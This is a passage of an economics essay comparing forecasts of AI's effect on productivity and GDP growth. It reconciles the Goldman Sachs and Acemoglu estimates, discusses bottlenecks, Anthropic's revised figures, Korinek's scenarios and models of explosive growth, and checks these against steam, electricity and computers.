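The highest published estimate is thirty times the lowest, but after recalculation the ratio is about five. Aghion and Bunel's estimate moves from third to first because of its 60% exposure, while Merali's drops from first to second and Anthropic's from second to third. The recalculated gains aren't necessarily better forecasts. Nobody has measured the 50% for language models, and leaving out logarithms understates the gain wherever cheaper work leads people to buy much more of it. But much of the disagreement among these four estimates comes from how the sum is set up, which new experiments on AI would not resolve.

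### Goldman Sachs replies to Acemoglu

The report by Nathan and Grimberg also contains a reply to Acemoglu from Joseph Briggs, who co-wrote Goldman Sachs's 2023 estimate. To compare the two forecasts, Briggs first converted the bank's 15% gain in labor productivity to a TFP gain of 9.2%, by multiplying it by a labor share of 62%. That is 8.7 percentage points above Acemoglu's lower figure of 0.53%.

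Briggs wrote that two differences explain over 80% of the 8.7-point gap between the Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu estimates. The larger one, worth about 4.6 points, is the share of work that AI takes over. Acemoglu's inputs imply 4.6% of all tasks (20% times 23%), while Goldman Sachs assumes 25%, and nearly all of this difference arises because the bank doesn't apply a cost test. The other difference, worth 2.4 points, is that Goldman Sachs counts what displaced workers produce in new jobs and what people produce in newly created tasks. The remaining 1.7 points come from larger savings on each task and higher output from workers who keep their jobs.

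These contributions depend on the order of the steps. Adding more tasks raises productivity by more if the saving on each task is already large, and increasing the saving does more if many tasks are already included. Briggs therefore calculated the split in both orders and averaged the results. Using logarithms gives a similar answer that doesn't depend on the order. The bank's figure is about 17 times Acemoglu's, and the share of tasks explains a factor of 5.4, or nearly 60% of the gap in logarithms.

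#### When the gains arrive

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. The bank's 25% applies once firms have fully adopted AI, while Acemoglu's 4.6% applies to the next ten years. Briggs wrote that he was "very sympathetic" to the argument that many exposed tasks aren't cost-effective to automate today and may not be within a decade. Acemoglu told Nathan and Grimberg that the forecasts differ more over timing than over AI's eventual potential.

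Briggs also estimated that AI would make US GDP 6.1% larger by a fixed date, 2034, which is still almost seven times Acemoglu's 0.9%. But the 6.1% leaves out two offsetting effects. Companies divert investment to AI from other technologies, and the bank would expect slower productivity growth without AI. The bank had raised its actual forecast for annual growth by only 0.4 percentage points by 2034. If that boost built up steadily over ten years, it would add about 2% to GDP.

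The opening summary of Nathan and Grimberg's report mixes the two timescales. It says Briggs expects AI to raise productivity by 9% and GDP by 6.1% over the next decade. But the 9% is the productivity gain after full adoption, and the GDP gain after full adoption is 15%.

Both sides probably chose values for the share of tasks that are too far from the middle for a ten-year forecast. If 20% of tasks are exposed to AI and firms can profitably use it for half of those, the share is 10%. Briggs's main argument for a higher share is that new technologies usually get cheaper quickly and that an AI application costs little to extend to more users once a firm has built it. This argument supports 25% better as a long-run figure than as a forecast for 2034.

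As of March 2026, the bank's economists had found no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the whole economy, according to Fortune (2026), although companies reported a median gain of about 30% in two specific uses. This is only weak evidence against Briggs, because the bank didn't expect a measurable effect before 2027.

#### New tasks

The disagreement about new tasks is harder to settle because Hulten's theorem covers only a fixed set of tasks. Briggs cites research by the MIT economist David Autor and colleagues, who found that 60% of US workers are in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. Information technology created jobs for web designers and digital marketers, for example, and indirectly raised demand for workers in healthcare and food services.

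Responding to the same evidence in his interview with Nathan and Grimberg, Acemoglu agreed that technology has created new work in the past but said this is "not a law of nature," because it depends on which technologies people invent and how they use them. He hopes AI will create new tasks, for instance by helping scientists design and test materials, but he doesn't assume it will.

Autor's research is good evidence that leaving out new tasks makes a long-run forecast too low, but it is weaker support for adding 2.4 points to a ten-year gain. The new occupations appeared over about eighty years and came from every technology of the period, and the number of people working in them doesn't show how much they added to productivity.

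## What the simple sum leaves out

The simple sum multiplies exposure, the feasible share and the task-level saving as if each task contributed to output separately. But fast tasks often depend on slow ones, and accounting for this would lower the estimate. The sum also leaves out new products, some of the investment AI requires, and any effect of AI on research, and counting these would raise the estimate.

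### Bottlenecks

Suppose a firm's staff spend 20 hours a week writing proposals and 20 hours meeting clients, and each proposal or meeting takes one hour. AI then makes the writing ten times as fast and leaves the meetings unchanged. The increase in the firm's output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

At an elasticity of one, output is the square root of proposals times meetings. It starts at √(20 × 20), or 20, and rises to √(200 × 20), or 63. At an elasticity of one half, output is 2 ÷ (1/proposals + 1/meetings). It also starts at 20 but rises only to 36, because the firm has too few meetings to make full use of the extra proposals. If the staff move about ten hours a week from writing to meetings, output reaches 46.

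| Elasticity | Staff can move hours | Output compared with before | Output if writing took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, but it gains nothing | 3.2 times | No limit |
| 0.5 | Yes | 2.3 times | 4 times |
| 0.5 | No | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | Yes | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | No | No change | No change |

Anthropic counts savings in logarithms, which amounts to assuming an elasticity of one. Acemoglu's sum matches the row with fixed proportions and staff who can move. Bottlenecks are therefore a good reason to lower Anthropic's 1.8 points but a poor one to lower Acemoglu's figure, because he already assumes that nobody wants more of a task when it gets cheaper. His savings are also too small for the elasticity to matter much. Bottlenecks would lower his estimate mainly if workers couldn't use the time they save for other work.

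The elasticity matters far more when AI does a lot of the work. If people can't move between tasks, the formula with an elasticity of 0.2 gives Jones's 19% rise in GDP from replacing half of the economy's inputs, while an elasticity of 0.5 would double GDP.

Nobody knows the right value. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which comes from an estimate for three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates range from below to above one, and that Jones and Tonetti assume a value lower than 0.5. All of these are based on earlier technologies and much smaller changes than a tenfold speedup.

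### Anthropic's January 2026 revision

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) repeated the company's productivity calculation with newer data. It used a million conversations from Claude.ai (the main website and app) and a million records from the API, which businesses use to connect Claude to their own software. Both datasets again gave 1.8 points a year. The report then corrected the estimate for tasks at which Claude fails and for bottlenecks within each occupation.

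| Extra US labor productivity growth, points a year | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Failed tasks | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Bottlenecks (elasticity 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Both corrections | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Easy substitution (elasticity 1.5), no correction for failures | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Press accounts differ because the same document contains several estimates. The Decoder's range of 1.0 to 1.2 includes only the correction for failed tasks. With both corrections, the estimate falls to between a third and a little under half of the original.

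With an elasticity of 1.5, workers can specialize in the tasks AI speeds up most. The API estimates vary more with the elasticity because businesses use the API for a narrower set of tasks, so more of each job stays at its old speed.

#### Correcting for failure

To allow for failures, Appel and colleagues multiplied the gain on each task by Claude's success rate, which Claude itself judged from the transcripts. On Claude.ai, the rate was about 70% for tasks that need less than a high school education and 66% for college-level ones. In the API data, it fell from around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more.

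This correction is probably too small. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes without AI and 12 with it, and AI fails one time in three. Multiplying the logarithmic gain by the success rate of two-thirds implies an average time of about 20 minutes. But if workers have to redo each failed task by hand, the average is 32 minutes (12 plus a third of 60). Appel and colleagues defend their method by describing tasks with several parts, where workers use AI only for the parts it does well. That seems realistic for an experienced user, but less so for someone who discovers an AI mistake after an hour.

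#### Correcting for bottlenecks

The bottleneck correction may be too large within occupations. Its formula weights each task by its original share of working time, so in the proposals example it would give 1.8 times, the result when staff can't move any hours between tasks, though many workers can move some. But the correction doesn't cover bottlenecks between occupations. Appel and colleagues correct each occupation separately, then add them together as if none could delay another. A law firm that drafts faster, for example, may still have to wait for a court.

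The corrections also overlap. Once slow tasks limit a job, it matters less whether AI does the fast ones perfectly, so allowing for failures takes 0.6 points off the original Claude.ai estimate but only about 0.1 off the estimate already corrected for bottlenecks.

### From faster tasks to more output

The clearest evidence of a bottleneck comes from software. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

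The two percentages would be consistent if coding were a little over a third of the work behind a release and AI left the rest unchanged. With coding 2.8 times as fast, the time per release would fall by about 23%, which allows 30% more releases. This is only a rough check, because 180% is the top of the range and coding activity isn't the same as coding speed. Programmers may also have split their work into smaller pieces or written code that nobody released. But a forecaster who assumed software output grew as much as coding activity would have overestimated the gain in output by a factor of six.

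Releases may not be the right measure of output either. If twice as many apps compete for the same users, the benefit to users may barely change. GDP counts what customers pay for the software, and the flat downloads suggest that this spending rose by less than 30%.

A similar problem arises between industries. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, point out that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, often end up with a smaller share of GDP. Their products get cheaper, and people spend the savings on things like healthcare and education, where productivity grows slowly. Economists call this the Baumol effect. It means growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve."

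Suppose AI raises productivity growth to 5% a year in industries that make up 30% of spending, while the rest stay at 1%. At first, the faster industries add 1.2 points a year to overall growth (30% of the four-point difference). At an elasticity of one half, their share of spending falls to about 23% after 20 years, and they then add only 0.9 points. A simple sum that keeps today's shares would still put their contribution at 1.2 points.

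The OECD's forecast allows for this shift. Filippucci, Gal and Schief modeled many industries that buy from one another, so a gain in one can lower costs in others, but spending can also move toward the industries that AI improves least. They still arrive at 0.25 to 0.6 points a year of TFP growth, several times Acemoglu's figure, so the Baumol effect alone is not enough to bring a forecast down to his level. The effect works slowly and matters most when the gains are large and confined to a few industries.

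### Investment, new tasks and the September 2026 scenarios

The usual allowance for extra investment, dividing the TFP gain by the labor share, can be too small when AI replaces workers. A firm that hands a task to AI needs computers to do it, while the person who used to do it can work on something else, so the economy has more machines and the same workers.

The model by Korinek and colleagues includes this effect. It starts with much the same formula as Acemoglu's, multiplying the share of tasks AI affects by how often people use AI for them, the gain on each use, and a labor share of 60%. In the "substantial" scenario this is 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.60, or about 3.2%. Bottlenecks, at an elasticity of 0.5, reduce it only to 2.9%. The model gives a GDP gain of 8.3%, compared with about 5% from simply dividing 2.9% by the labor share, because automation leads to so much extra capital.

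The table shows the assumptions and results for the start of 2030. Percentage gains are relative to an economy without AI that grows by 2% a year.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | | |
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Time or cost saved on that work | 26% | 36% | 55% |
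| Part of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results** | | | |
| TFP | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
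| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Cognitive occupations are management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of US workers. In the model, AI affects only these jobs. When it displaces workers, many have to look for work elsewhere, and unemployment rises if they can't switch quickly.

All three scenarios start in mid-2026 with AI affecting 14% of tasks and people using it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4% of all work. To reach 30% by January 2030, AI's share would have to grow by about 140% a year, compared with about 85% in the substantial scenario and 35% in the modest one. The three paths hardly differ before 2028. The researchers don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

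The assumed savings start at 26% to 36%, based on field trials and results from leading firms, and reach 55% by 2030 in the extreme scenario, still far below the 80% in Anthropic's 2025 estimate. The large GDP gain in that scenario comes mostly from how much work AI takes over and how much capital follows.

That makes the supply of capital important. Korinek and colleagues assume that when the return on capital rises by 1%, its supply rises by 3%. If supply rose by only 1%, the extreme scenario's GDP gain would be 21% instead of 32%. If unlimited capital were available at an unchanged return, the gain would be 43%. They chose the fairly high value of 3% because investors can finance computing capacity from around the world and companies can build it in a year or two. Shortages of chips or electricity would be a reason to choose a lower value.

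#### What new tasks add

Korinek and colleagues cite research by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo comparing the new tasks people gained with the old ones machines took over. New tasks roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987, but from 1987 to 2017 there were only about half as many new tasks as automated ones. In the modest scenario, the more recent ratio continues.

In the model, new tasks return work and income to cognitive workers but don't make the economy more productive. They lower GDP slightly, because people do work that machines would otherwise have done. Neither the model nor the simple sum counts the value of new products themselves, such as a new medicine or a new kind of entertainment. That is a reason to think both estimates are too low over long periods, though nobody has a good way to estimate this value in advance.

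### AI in research

If AI helps people discover new technologies, it could raise growth in industries that never use AI. Acemoglu left this out of his forecast because he thought changes on that scale were unlikely within ten years.

AI's research results in 2026 make the assumption look much weaker than it did in 2024. In October, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026), which is based on a proof by an internal Anthropic model, gives a faster way to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero than many experts had thought possible.

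These results show that AI can do original research at the highest level, at least where someone can check the answer without a laboratory. They show very little about economic output. The new method for the three-number problem is a major advance in theory, but no company will save much money by using it. It lowers the exponent in the running time from 2 to 1.9992, which means about 1% fewer steps for a list of a million numbers, before allowing for the method's overhead.

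Discoveries with obvious commercial value still have to pass through slower stages. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave a drug found with AI to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk, which suggests that testing is the bottleneck.

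#### How much faster research could add

In the model by Korinek and colleagues, AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer, because research gets a fixed share of GDP. Even in the extreme scenario, this adds just 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030. Korinek and colleagues describe this as probably a lower limit. In their model, discoveries make workers more productive but don't improve AI, and AI is no more useful to scientists than to the economy as a whole.

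The same research equation gives a much larger effect if AI helps scientists directly. Suppose research is half thinking and half laboratory work, and AI makes the thinking ten times as fast. As in the proposals example, total research would roughly double. An immediate, permanent doubling would leave the stock of ideas about 12% higher after ten years and 27% higher in the long run. The ten-year gain is around 1.1 percentage points a year, about nine times the upper end of Acemoglu's main range for GDP.

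This case is hypothetical, and it assumes that firms use new ideas as soon as someone has them. The gain also slows over time, because the equation makes new ideas harder to find as the stock of ideas grows. But the case shows that AI's effect on research could matter more than all the time AI saves in offices. The evidence for some effect is now fairly good, so a forecast that sets it at zero for ten years is no longer cautious in the ordinary sense.

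The potential gains differ greatly between fields. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports on scenarios by Alex Imas and coauthors in which AI takes over the nonphysical part of research. In these scenarios, scientific output doubles in some fields and rises 15-fold in computer science and statistics. The fields that need the fewest experiments therefore gain the most, while medicine and materials, where a discovery might raise economic output most directly, depend heavily on physical work.

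AI research is a special case, because better AI could speed up every other field and then improve itself again. Windows on Theory lists four possible results of automating it: runaway progress, a lasting acceleration, a one-time boost, or only enough help to keep progress at its present rate. Nobody knows which will happen. Korinek and colleagues avoid the question by making AI's improvement an assumption of each scenario.

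### How models reach double-digit growth

In an ordinary growth model, each added machine raises output by less than the last because the number of workers stays the same. If capital earns 40% of income, doubling the machines raises output by about 32%. But if AI and robots can do all the work, doubling the machines doubles output, and firms can reinvest that output in more machines.

In the simplest version, the growth rate is the share of output that people reinvest, times the output per dollar of machines, minus the rate at which machines wear out. Korinek and colleagues assume $3.50 of capital for each dollar of annual output, with 5% wearing out each year. If people reinvested a quarter of output, growth would be only about 2% a year, even with full automation. If a dollar of machines instead produced a dollar of output a year, growth would be 20%. But computer chips become obsolete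 quickly, and replacing 20% of the machines each year would cut growth to 5%. Explosive growth therefore requires machines that can do everything and are also cheap compared with what they produce.

Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* gives similar conditions. If computing costs no more than it does today, and running an AI worker takes about as much computation as a human brain, the number of AI workers could grow by double-digit percentages every year. Epoch AI considers those costs very uncertain. The argument comes from *Explosive growth from AI automation*, in which Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They found most unlikely to be decisive, but concluded only that explosive growth was plausible.

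#### Korinek and Suh, and GATE

Korinek and Suh's growth rate of 18% comes from a scenario in which AI can do all human work within 20 years. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* also quotes a faster version, in which full automation takes five years and output doubles every four years. That is growth of about 19% a year, so faster automation mainly makes growth speed up sooner.

Wages fall by about 85% in the 20-year scenario, because workers can't earn more than it costs to have a machine do the same job. In the extreme scenario that Korinek later published with Anthropic, wages outside cognitive occupations rise by a third, because AI in that model can't do physical work and people who can do it become scarce and valuable.

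Epoch AI reports that in its GATE model with default settings, growth passes 30% a year once AI has automated somewhere between 50% and 70% of tasks. The model accounts for bottlenecks. Its substitution setting is equivalent to an elasticity of about 0.6, close to the 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use.

The two models also give fairly similar growth rates for the same amount of automation. When AI does 30% of the work, growth is 15.4% in the extreme scenario and could be above 20% in GATE. The comparison is loose because one model covers the US and the other the world, and they define automation differently. Still, it suggests that much of the gap between GATE and moderate forecasts comes from how soon AI takes over a large part of the economy's work. GATE's lead author doesn't expect average growth of 30% himself.

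#### Weak links

Jones (2026) expects a slower version of the same process, unfolding over decades. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, he compares the economy to a chain whose weakest links are the tasks that machines can't yet do. Growth stays modest while many of these tasks remain. If AI eventually automates nearly all of them, growth could exceed 5% a year, compared with an average of about 2% per person over the past 150 years. Jones began working for Anthropic in June 2026, but the company approached him only after he had finished the paper.

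Both sides are using their models far outside the conditions economists have observed. A participant in Asterisk's debate on explosive growth warned that simplifications that are harmless in ordinary times may matter a great deal under such conditions. The warning applies equally to the assumption that investors will keep paying for more machines and to elasticities estimated from older technologies.

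### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that nothing in standard growth theory rules out double-digit growth. They show that a slightly extended textbook model can produce it with parameter values that look harmless. Their objection is that five assumptions would all have to hold within the next 10 to 15 years:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce.
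3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy economic value.
5. Technology improves explosively because AI automates research.

Growth reaches 15.4% in Anthropic's extreme scenario, even though AI does no physical work and faster research adds almost nothing. A year of double-digit growth therefore doesn't strictly require economy-wide automation or faster research, but sustaining it probably does. If AI's share of all work continued to multiply by 2.4 a year, AI would run out of cognitive work less than a year after January 2030. Growth would then have to come from robots, better AI or new discoveries.

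Spending is the most serious obstacle. Moll and Imas argue that it could be kept from going to automated products by jobs too messy to automate, services people want from another person, and physical inputs such as land that AI can't multiply. As machine-made goods get cheaper, a growing share of spending would go to everything else, and growth would slow, as in the Baumol effect. Optimists can answer that many of these obstacles are temporary, because better robots could do messy jobs and better technology could use less of scarce materials. Jones agrees that most weak links may eventually disappear but expects it to take decades, which supports Moll and Imas on the period they discuss. Some people will also keep preferring human teachers and nurses after machines can do those jobs.

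One worry is that displaced workers can't afford what the machines produce. In the extreme scenario, total labor income is almost the same as it would be without AI, while capital income is 81% higher. The reply is that capital owners can spend or reinvest their income, and governments can redistribute some of it. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transfers of about 9% of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income as high as it would have been without AI. But their model doesn't allow for falling demand to cause a recession, so it can't show that the worry is mistaken.

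Cyberattacks are the weakest of the five objections. Growth could continue despite many attacks if the losses were small compared with the gains. An attack that destroyed 1% of a year's output would take one percentage point off that year's growth, and growth would be higher the following year as the economy recovered. Only frequent or very large attacks, or a fear of them that kept firms from using AI, would hold growth down for long.

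A more general reply is that the assumptions are not independent. If they were, and each had a 60% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be about 8%. But AI good enough to automate most research would probably also be good at designing robots, finding substitutes for scarce materials and defending computer networks, so the combined chance is higher than multiplying the separate chances would give.

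Moll and Imas still have the better argument against sustained double-digit growth within 15 years, because AI would have to spread through the physical economy as well as through offices. Their case against a single exceptional year is weaker, and they would lose their bet if growth reached 15% in even one year. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that the economist Arnold Kling put the odds at four to one against such a year. At those odds, betting on such a year makes money on average if its chance is above 20%.

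## Checks from past technologies and from the record to 2026

A forecaster who expects AI to have a very large or tiny effect should be able to explain why it would beat steam, electricity and computers or fall far short of them. Economists have estimated how much each of those technologies added to growth, and there are now almost four years of data since the release of ChatGPT.

### Growth rates to compare with

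| Measure | Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| US output per person | Past 150 years | About 2% |
| US labor productivity | 1889 to 2012 | About 2.25% |
| US labor productivity | 1913–1950 | 3.3% |
| US labor productivity | Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| US labor productivity | 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
| US labor productivity | Since the end of 2019 | 2.3% |
| US total factor productivity | Since the early 2000s | Under 1% |
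| Japanese labor productivity | 1950–1974 | 7.1% |

The three most recent labor productivity figures for US nonfarm businesses come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The rate since 1889 comes from *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013), and the TFP figure comes from Anthropic. *Growth accounting in economic history* (Crafts and Woltjer, 2021) gives the rates for 1913–1950 and for Japan. The figure for output per person is the one Jones uses.

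Japan's 7.1% is the fastest rate in Crafts and Woltjer's tables. At that rate, an hour of work became about five times as productive in 24 years. Italy's rate was 6.7% over the same period, and Taiwan's was 6.1% from 1960 to 1990. All three were catching up with richer countries.

Whether a forecast looks extreme depends on what growth would be without AI. Goldman Sachs forecast a gain of 1.5 percentage points, which would raise US labor productivity growth to 3% if the 2007–2019 rate continued. That would be high for a decade but not unprecedented. The same gain would raise the average rate since 1947 to 3.7%, faster than in 1913–1950. Anthropic said its own estimated gain of 1.8 points would double the post-2019 growth rate, which was 1.8% in the data it used. That rate is 2.3% in the latest data, so the same gain would no longer double it.

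### Steam, electricity and computers

Growth accounting divides an economy's growth among its sources. For a technology such as steam power, economists add up two contributions. One comes from giving each worker more of the equipment, and its size depends on the equipment's share of national income. The other comes from producing the equipment or its power more cheaply.

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, applies the method to Britain. From 1870 to 1910, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, and steam engines earned 2.2% of national income. Multiplying the two gives 0.09 percentage points of growth a year. Over those years, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. With 9.7 million horsepower in use, that saved £38 million, or 1.8% of GDP. Spread over forty years, the saving adds 0.05 points a year. Railways contributed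 0.07 points, for a total of 0.21.

The table gives the contributions of three technologies to labor productivity growth, in percentage points a year. The steam estimates are from Crafts, and the rest are from Crafts and Woltjer.

| Technology | Before the peak | Peak | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 0.02 (1800–1830) | 0.38 (1850–1870) | 0.21 (1870–1910) |
| Electricity, US | 0.10 (1899–1919) | 0.37 (1919–1929) | 0.20 (1929–1941) |
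| Computers, software and communications, US | 0.77 (1974–1995) | 1.50 (1995–2004) | 0.64 (2004–2012) |

Steam added very little to British growth during the Industrial Revolution. James Watt patented his engine in 1769, but in 1830 British steam engines supplied only as much power as water wheels. British labor productivity grew by just 0.3% a year between 1800 and 1830. A revolutionary technology can therefore hardly affect national growth for decades, because its effect depends on how much of the economy uses it.

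The estimate for electricity is the least certain. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts 2001) puts electricity's contribution for 1919–1929 at 0.98 points, more than two and a half times the later estimate. Most of the difference comes from spillovers, meaning productivity gains in factories beyond the normal return on their electric motors. Spillovers account for about 0.7 points of the earlier estimate but only 0.23 of the later one.

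The evidence for computers is better. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel found that US labor productivity growth was 1.04 percentage points higher in 1996–1999 than in 1991–1995, according to the San Francisco Fed. Wider use of information technology accounted for 0.45 points of the increase and more efficient production of it for 0.37, together almost four-fifths of the total.

#### Contribution and speed-up

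The 1.50 points for computers is their whole contribution, but they were already contributing 0.77 points before 1995, so they sped up growth by only about 0.7 points. Even the whole contribution doesn't show how much slower growth would have been without computers, since firms would have invested some of the money they spent on computers in something else. Crafts warns that estimating this would take a much more complex model.

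Hatzius and colleagues supported Goldman Sachs's forecast of a 1.5-point boost by noting that growth had risen by about that much after the electric motor and the personal computer. But growth accounting attributes only part of those booms to the technologies. Computers raised growth by about half as much as the bank's comparison implies, and electricity contributed between 0.4 and 1 point in its best decade. These precedents therefore support a 1.5-point boost only if AI contributes more than either technology did, or if other things happen to raise growth at the same time.

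### Why the gains came late

Crafts estimates that steam's largest effect came about 80 years after Watt's engine, and electricity's about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. The published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), puts steam's peak about 100 years after Watt's engine. For computers, the delay depends on the starting point. Their effect peaked in 1995–2004, about 40 years after the microchip but less than 25 years after the first popular personal computers.

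Part of the delay was technical. Early steam engines burned so much coal that water power remained cheaper for many uses. The cost of steam power hardly fell between 1800 and 1830, then dropped by more than half over the next forty years as engineers learned to build safe high-pressure boilers.

The rest came from reorganizing work. Aghion and Bunel summarize the economic historian Paul David's account of how this happened with the electric motor. In early factories, one large power source turned a long central shaft, and every machine had to stand where it could connect to that shaft. Replacing the steam engine with one big electric motor changed little. The large gains came when each machine had its own small motor and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

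Factories could then have a single story and a lighter structure, and materials moved through them more easily. TFP growth in US manufacturing rose from 0.5% a year in 1899–1919 to 5.3% in 1919–1929, and Crafts attributes 2.4 percentage points of the 5.3% to these separate motors. The IMF (2025) describes similar changes for the other technologies, with steam moving workers into factories and computers changing how firms handle administration.

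#### The productivity J-curve

Reorganization also distorts productivity statistics. Firms that adopt a new technology spend a lot of time on training, redesigning work and building up data. National accounts leave out most of this investment, so measured productivity at first grows more slowly than actual productivity. Later, when the investment starts to raise output, measured productivity grows faster than actual productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this effect the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper.

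Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million of services a year, and ten of them then spend a year redesigning the work around AI. The firm sells $9 million that year, so its measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten employees have built something valuable. The next year all 100 do their usual work and produce $10.6 million. Measured productivity rises by 18%, but the true improvement is 6% over the original $10 million.

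The same thing could hide some of AI's effect now. If this kind of work grew from nothing to 1% of all working hours over two years, it would lower measured growth by half a percentage point a year. That reduction would end once the share stopped rising, so the J-curve can't explain slow growth indefinitely.

BNP Paribas applies the J-curve to AI in a review of forecasts. The argument is hard to test because any disappointing figure fits it until the later boom either arrives or doesn't. Researchers could test it sooner with records from individual firms. Agyekum (2026), in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, has designed a way to look for an early dip among Canadian firms, but has so far tried it only on simulated data.

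### Aghion and Bunel's historical method

Besides their task-based estimate, Aghion and Bunel made a simpler one by assuming that AI will raise growth as much as an earlier technology did. They compared labor productivity growth during each boom with growth just before it:

- **Electricity in Europe:** growth rose from 1.8% a year in 1899–1913 to 3.1% in 1921–1932, a gain of 1.3 points.
- **Digital technology in the US:** growth rose from 1.4% a year in 1984–1995 to 2.2% in 1996–2007, a gain of 0.8 points.

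They concluded that AI should add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade, and that the boost would end once the whole economy had adopted AI. In both of their examples, growth after the boom fell below its pre-boom rate, to 1.4% in Europe and 1.0% in the US.

The task-based estimate of 0.68 points of TFP equals about 1.2 points of labor productivity, which is within the historical range. The task-based and historical methods use different evidence, so their agreement is mildly reassuring, even though the task-based estimate relies on a weak exposure figure.

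Growth accounting supports the digital figure, giving almost the same speed-up of about 0.7 points. The electricity figure is less reliable because the method attributes all of the faster growth in European productivity in the 1920s to electricity. Aghion and Bunel left out 1914–1920 to avoid the effects of the First World War and the reconstruction that followed, but some of the recovery probably continued after 1920.

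The method is weakest on timing. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, and Aghion and Bunel count AI's thirty years from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent, which puts the boom in the 2020s. Counting from ChatGPT's release would put it in the 2050s, and the historical record doesn't show which starting date is right.

The economist Jonathan Haskel has also projected AI's effect from recent trends in investment in software, data and other intangible assets. According to MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute where he spoke, his central estimate is up to 1 point a year of labor productivity growth in the US and about 0.3 in Europe. The US figure is close to Aghion and Bunel's digital case, which is unsurprising because both assume that AI will behave much like earlier software.

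### How well the comparison holds

AI could spread faster than earlier technologies because people already own the equipment it requires. Factory owners had to buy motors and often put up new buildings, while an office worker can open a chatbot in a browser. The share of Canadian businesses using AI tripled in two years, reaching 19.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Agyekum. But a firm that gives everyone a chatbot still needs to reorganize, just as a factory that replaced its steam engine with one big motor did.

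Early results can also make the eventual gain look too large. Agyekum points out that the firms that adopt first are often those with the most to gain. If later adopters benefit less, forecasters who apply the early results to all firms will overestimate the total.

AI's effects could also last longer. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare three kinds of invention. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. The dynamo, an electric generator, kept leading to further inventions. The microscope made new scientific discoveries possible. If AI turns out to be like the microscope, comparing it with electric motors will understate how much and for how long it raises growth.

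#### Three cases are very few

Steam, electricity and computers are a weak basis for predicting AI. Economists study them because they succeeded, so the comparison omits technologies that once looked just as promising but disappointed. The statistics also differ, because official US figures adjust computer prices for quality and nobody has done the same for steam engines. Crafts estimates that the adjustment adds a little under 0.2 points to the contribution of computers, which is not enough to explain their lead over steam.

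A rough calculation shows that three cases are too few to predict a new technology's effect with much precision. Their peak contributions to productivity growth were 0.38, 0.37 and 1.50 percentage points a year, an average of 0.75. If they were a random sample from a bell curve, the usual 95% range for a fourth technology would run from −2.5 to 4 points. That range includes every bank and consultancy forecast of AI's effect on productivity growth, along with Acemoglu's. It excludes double-digit growth only because a bell curve makes values far from the average very unlikely, and three cases are too few to show that a bell curve is right.

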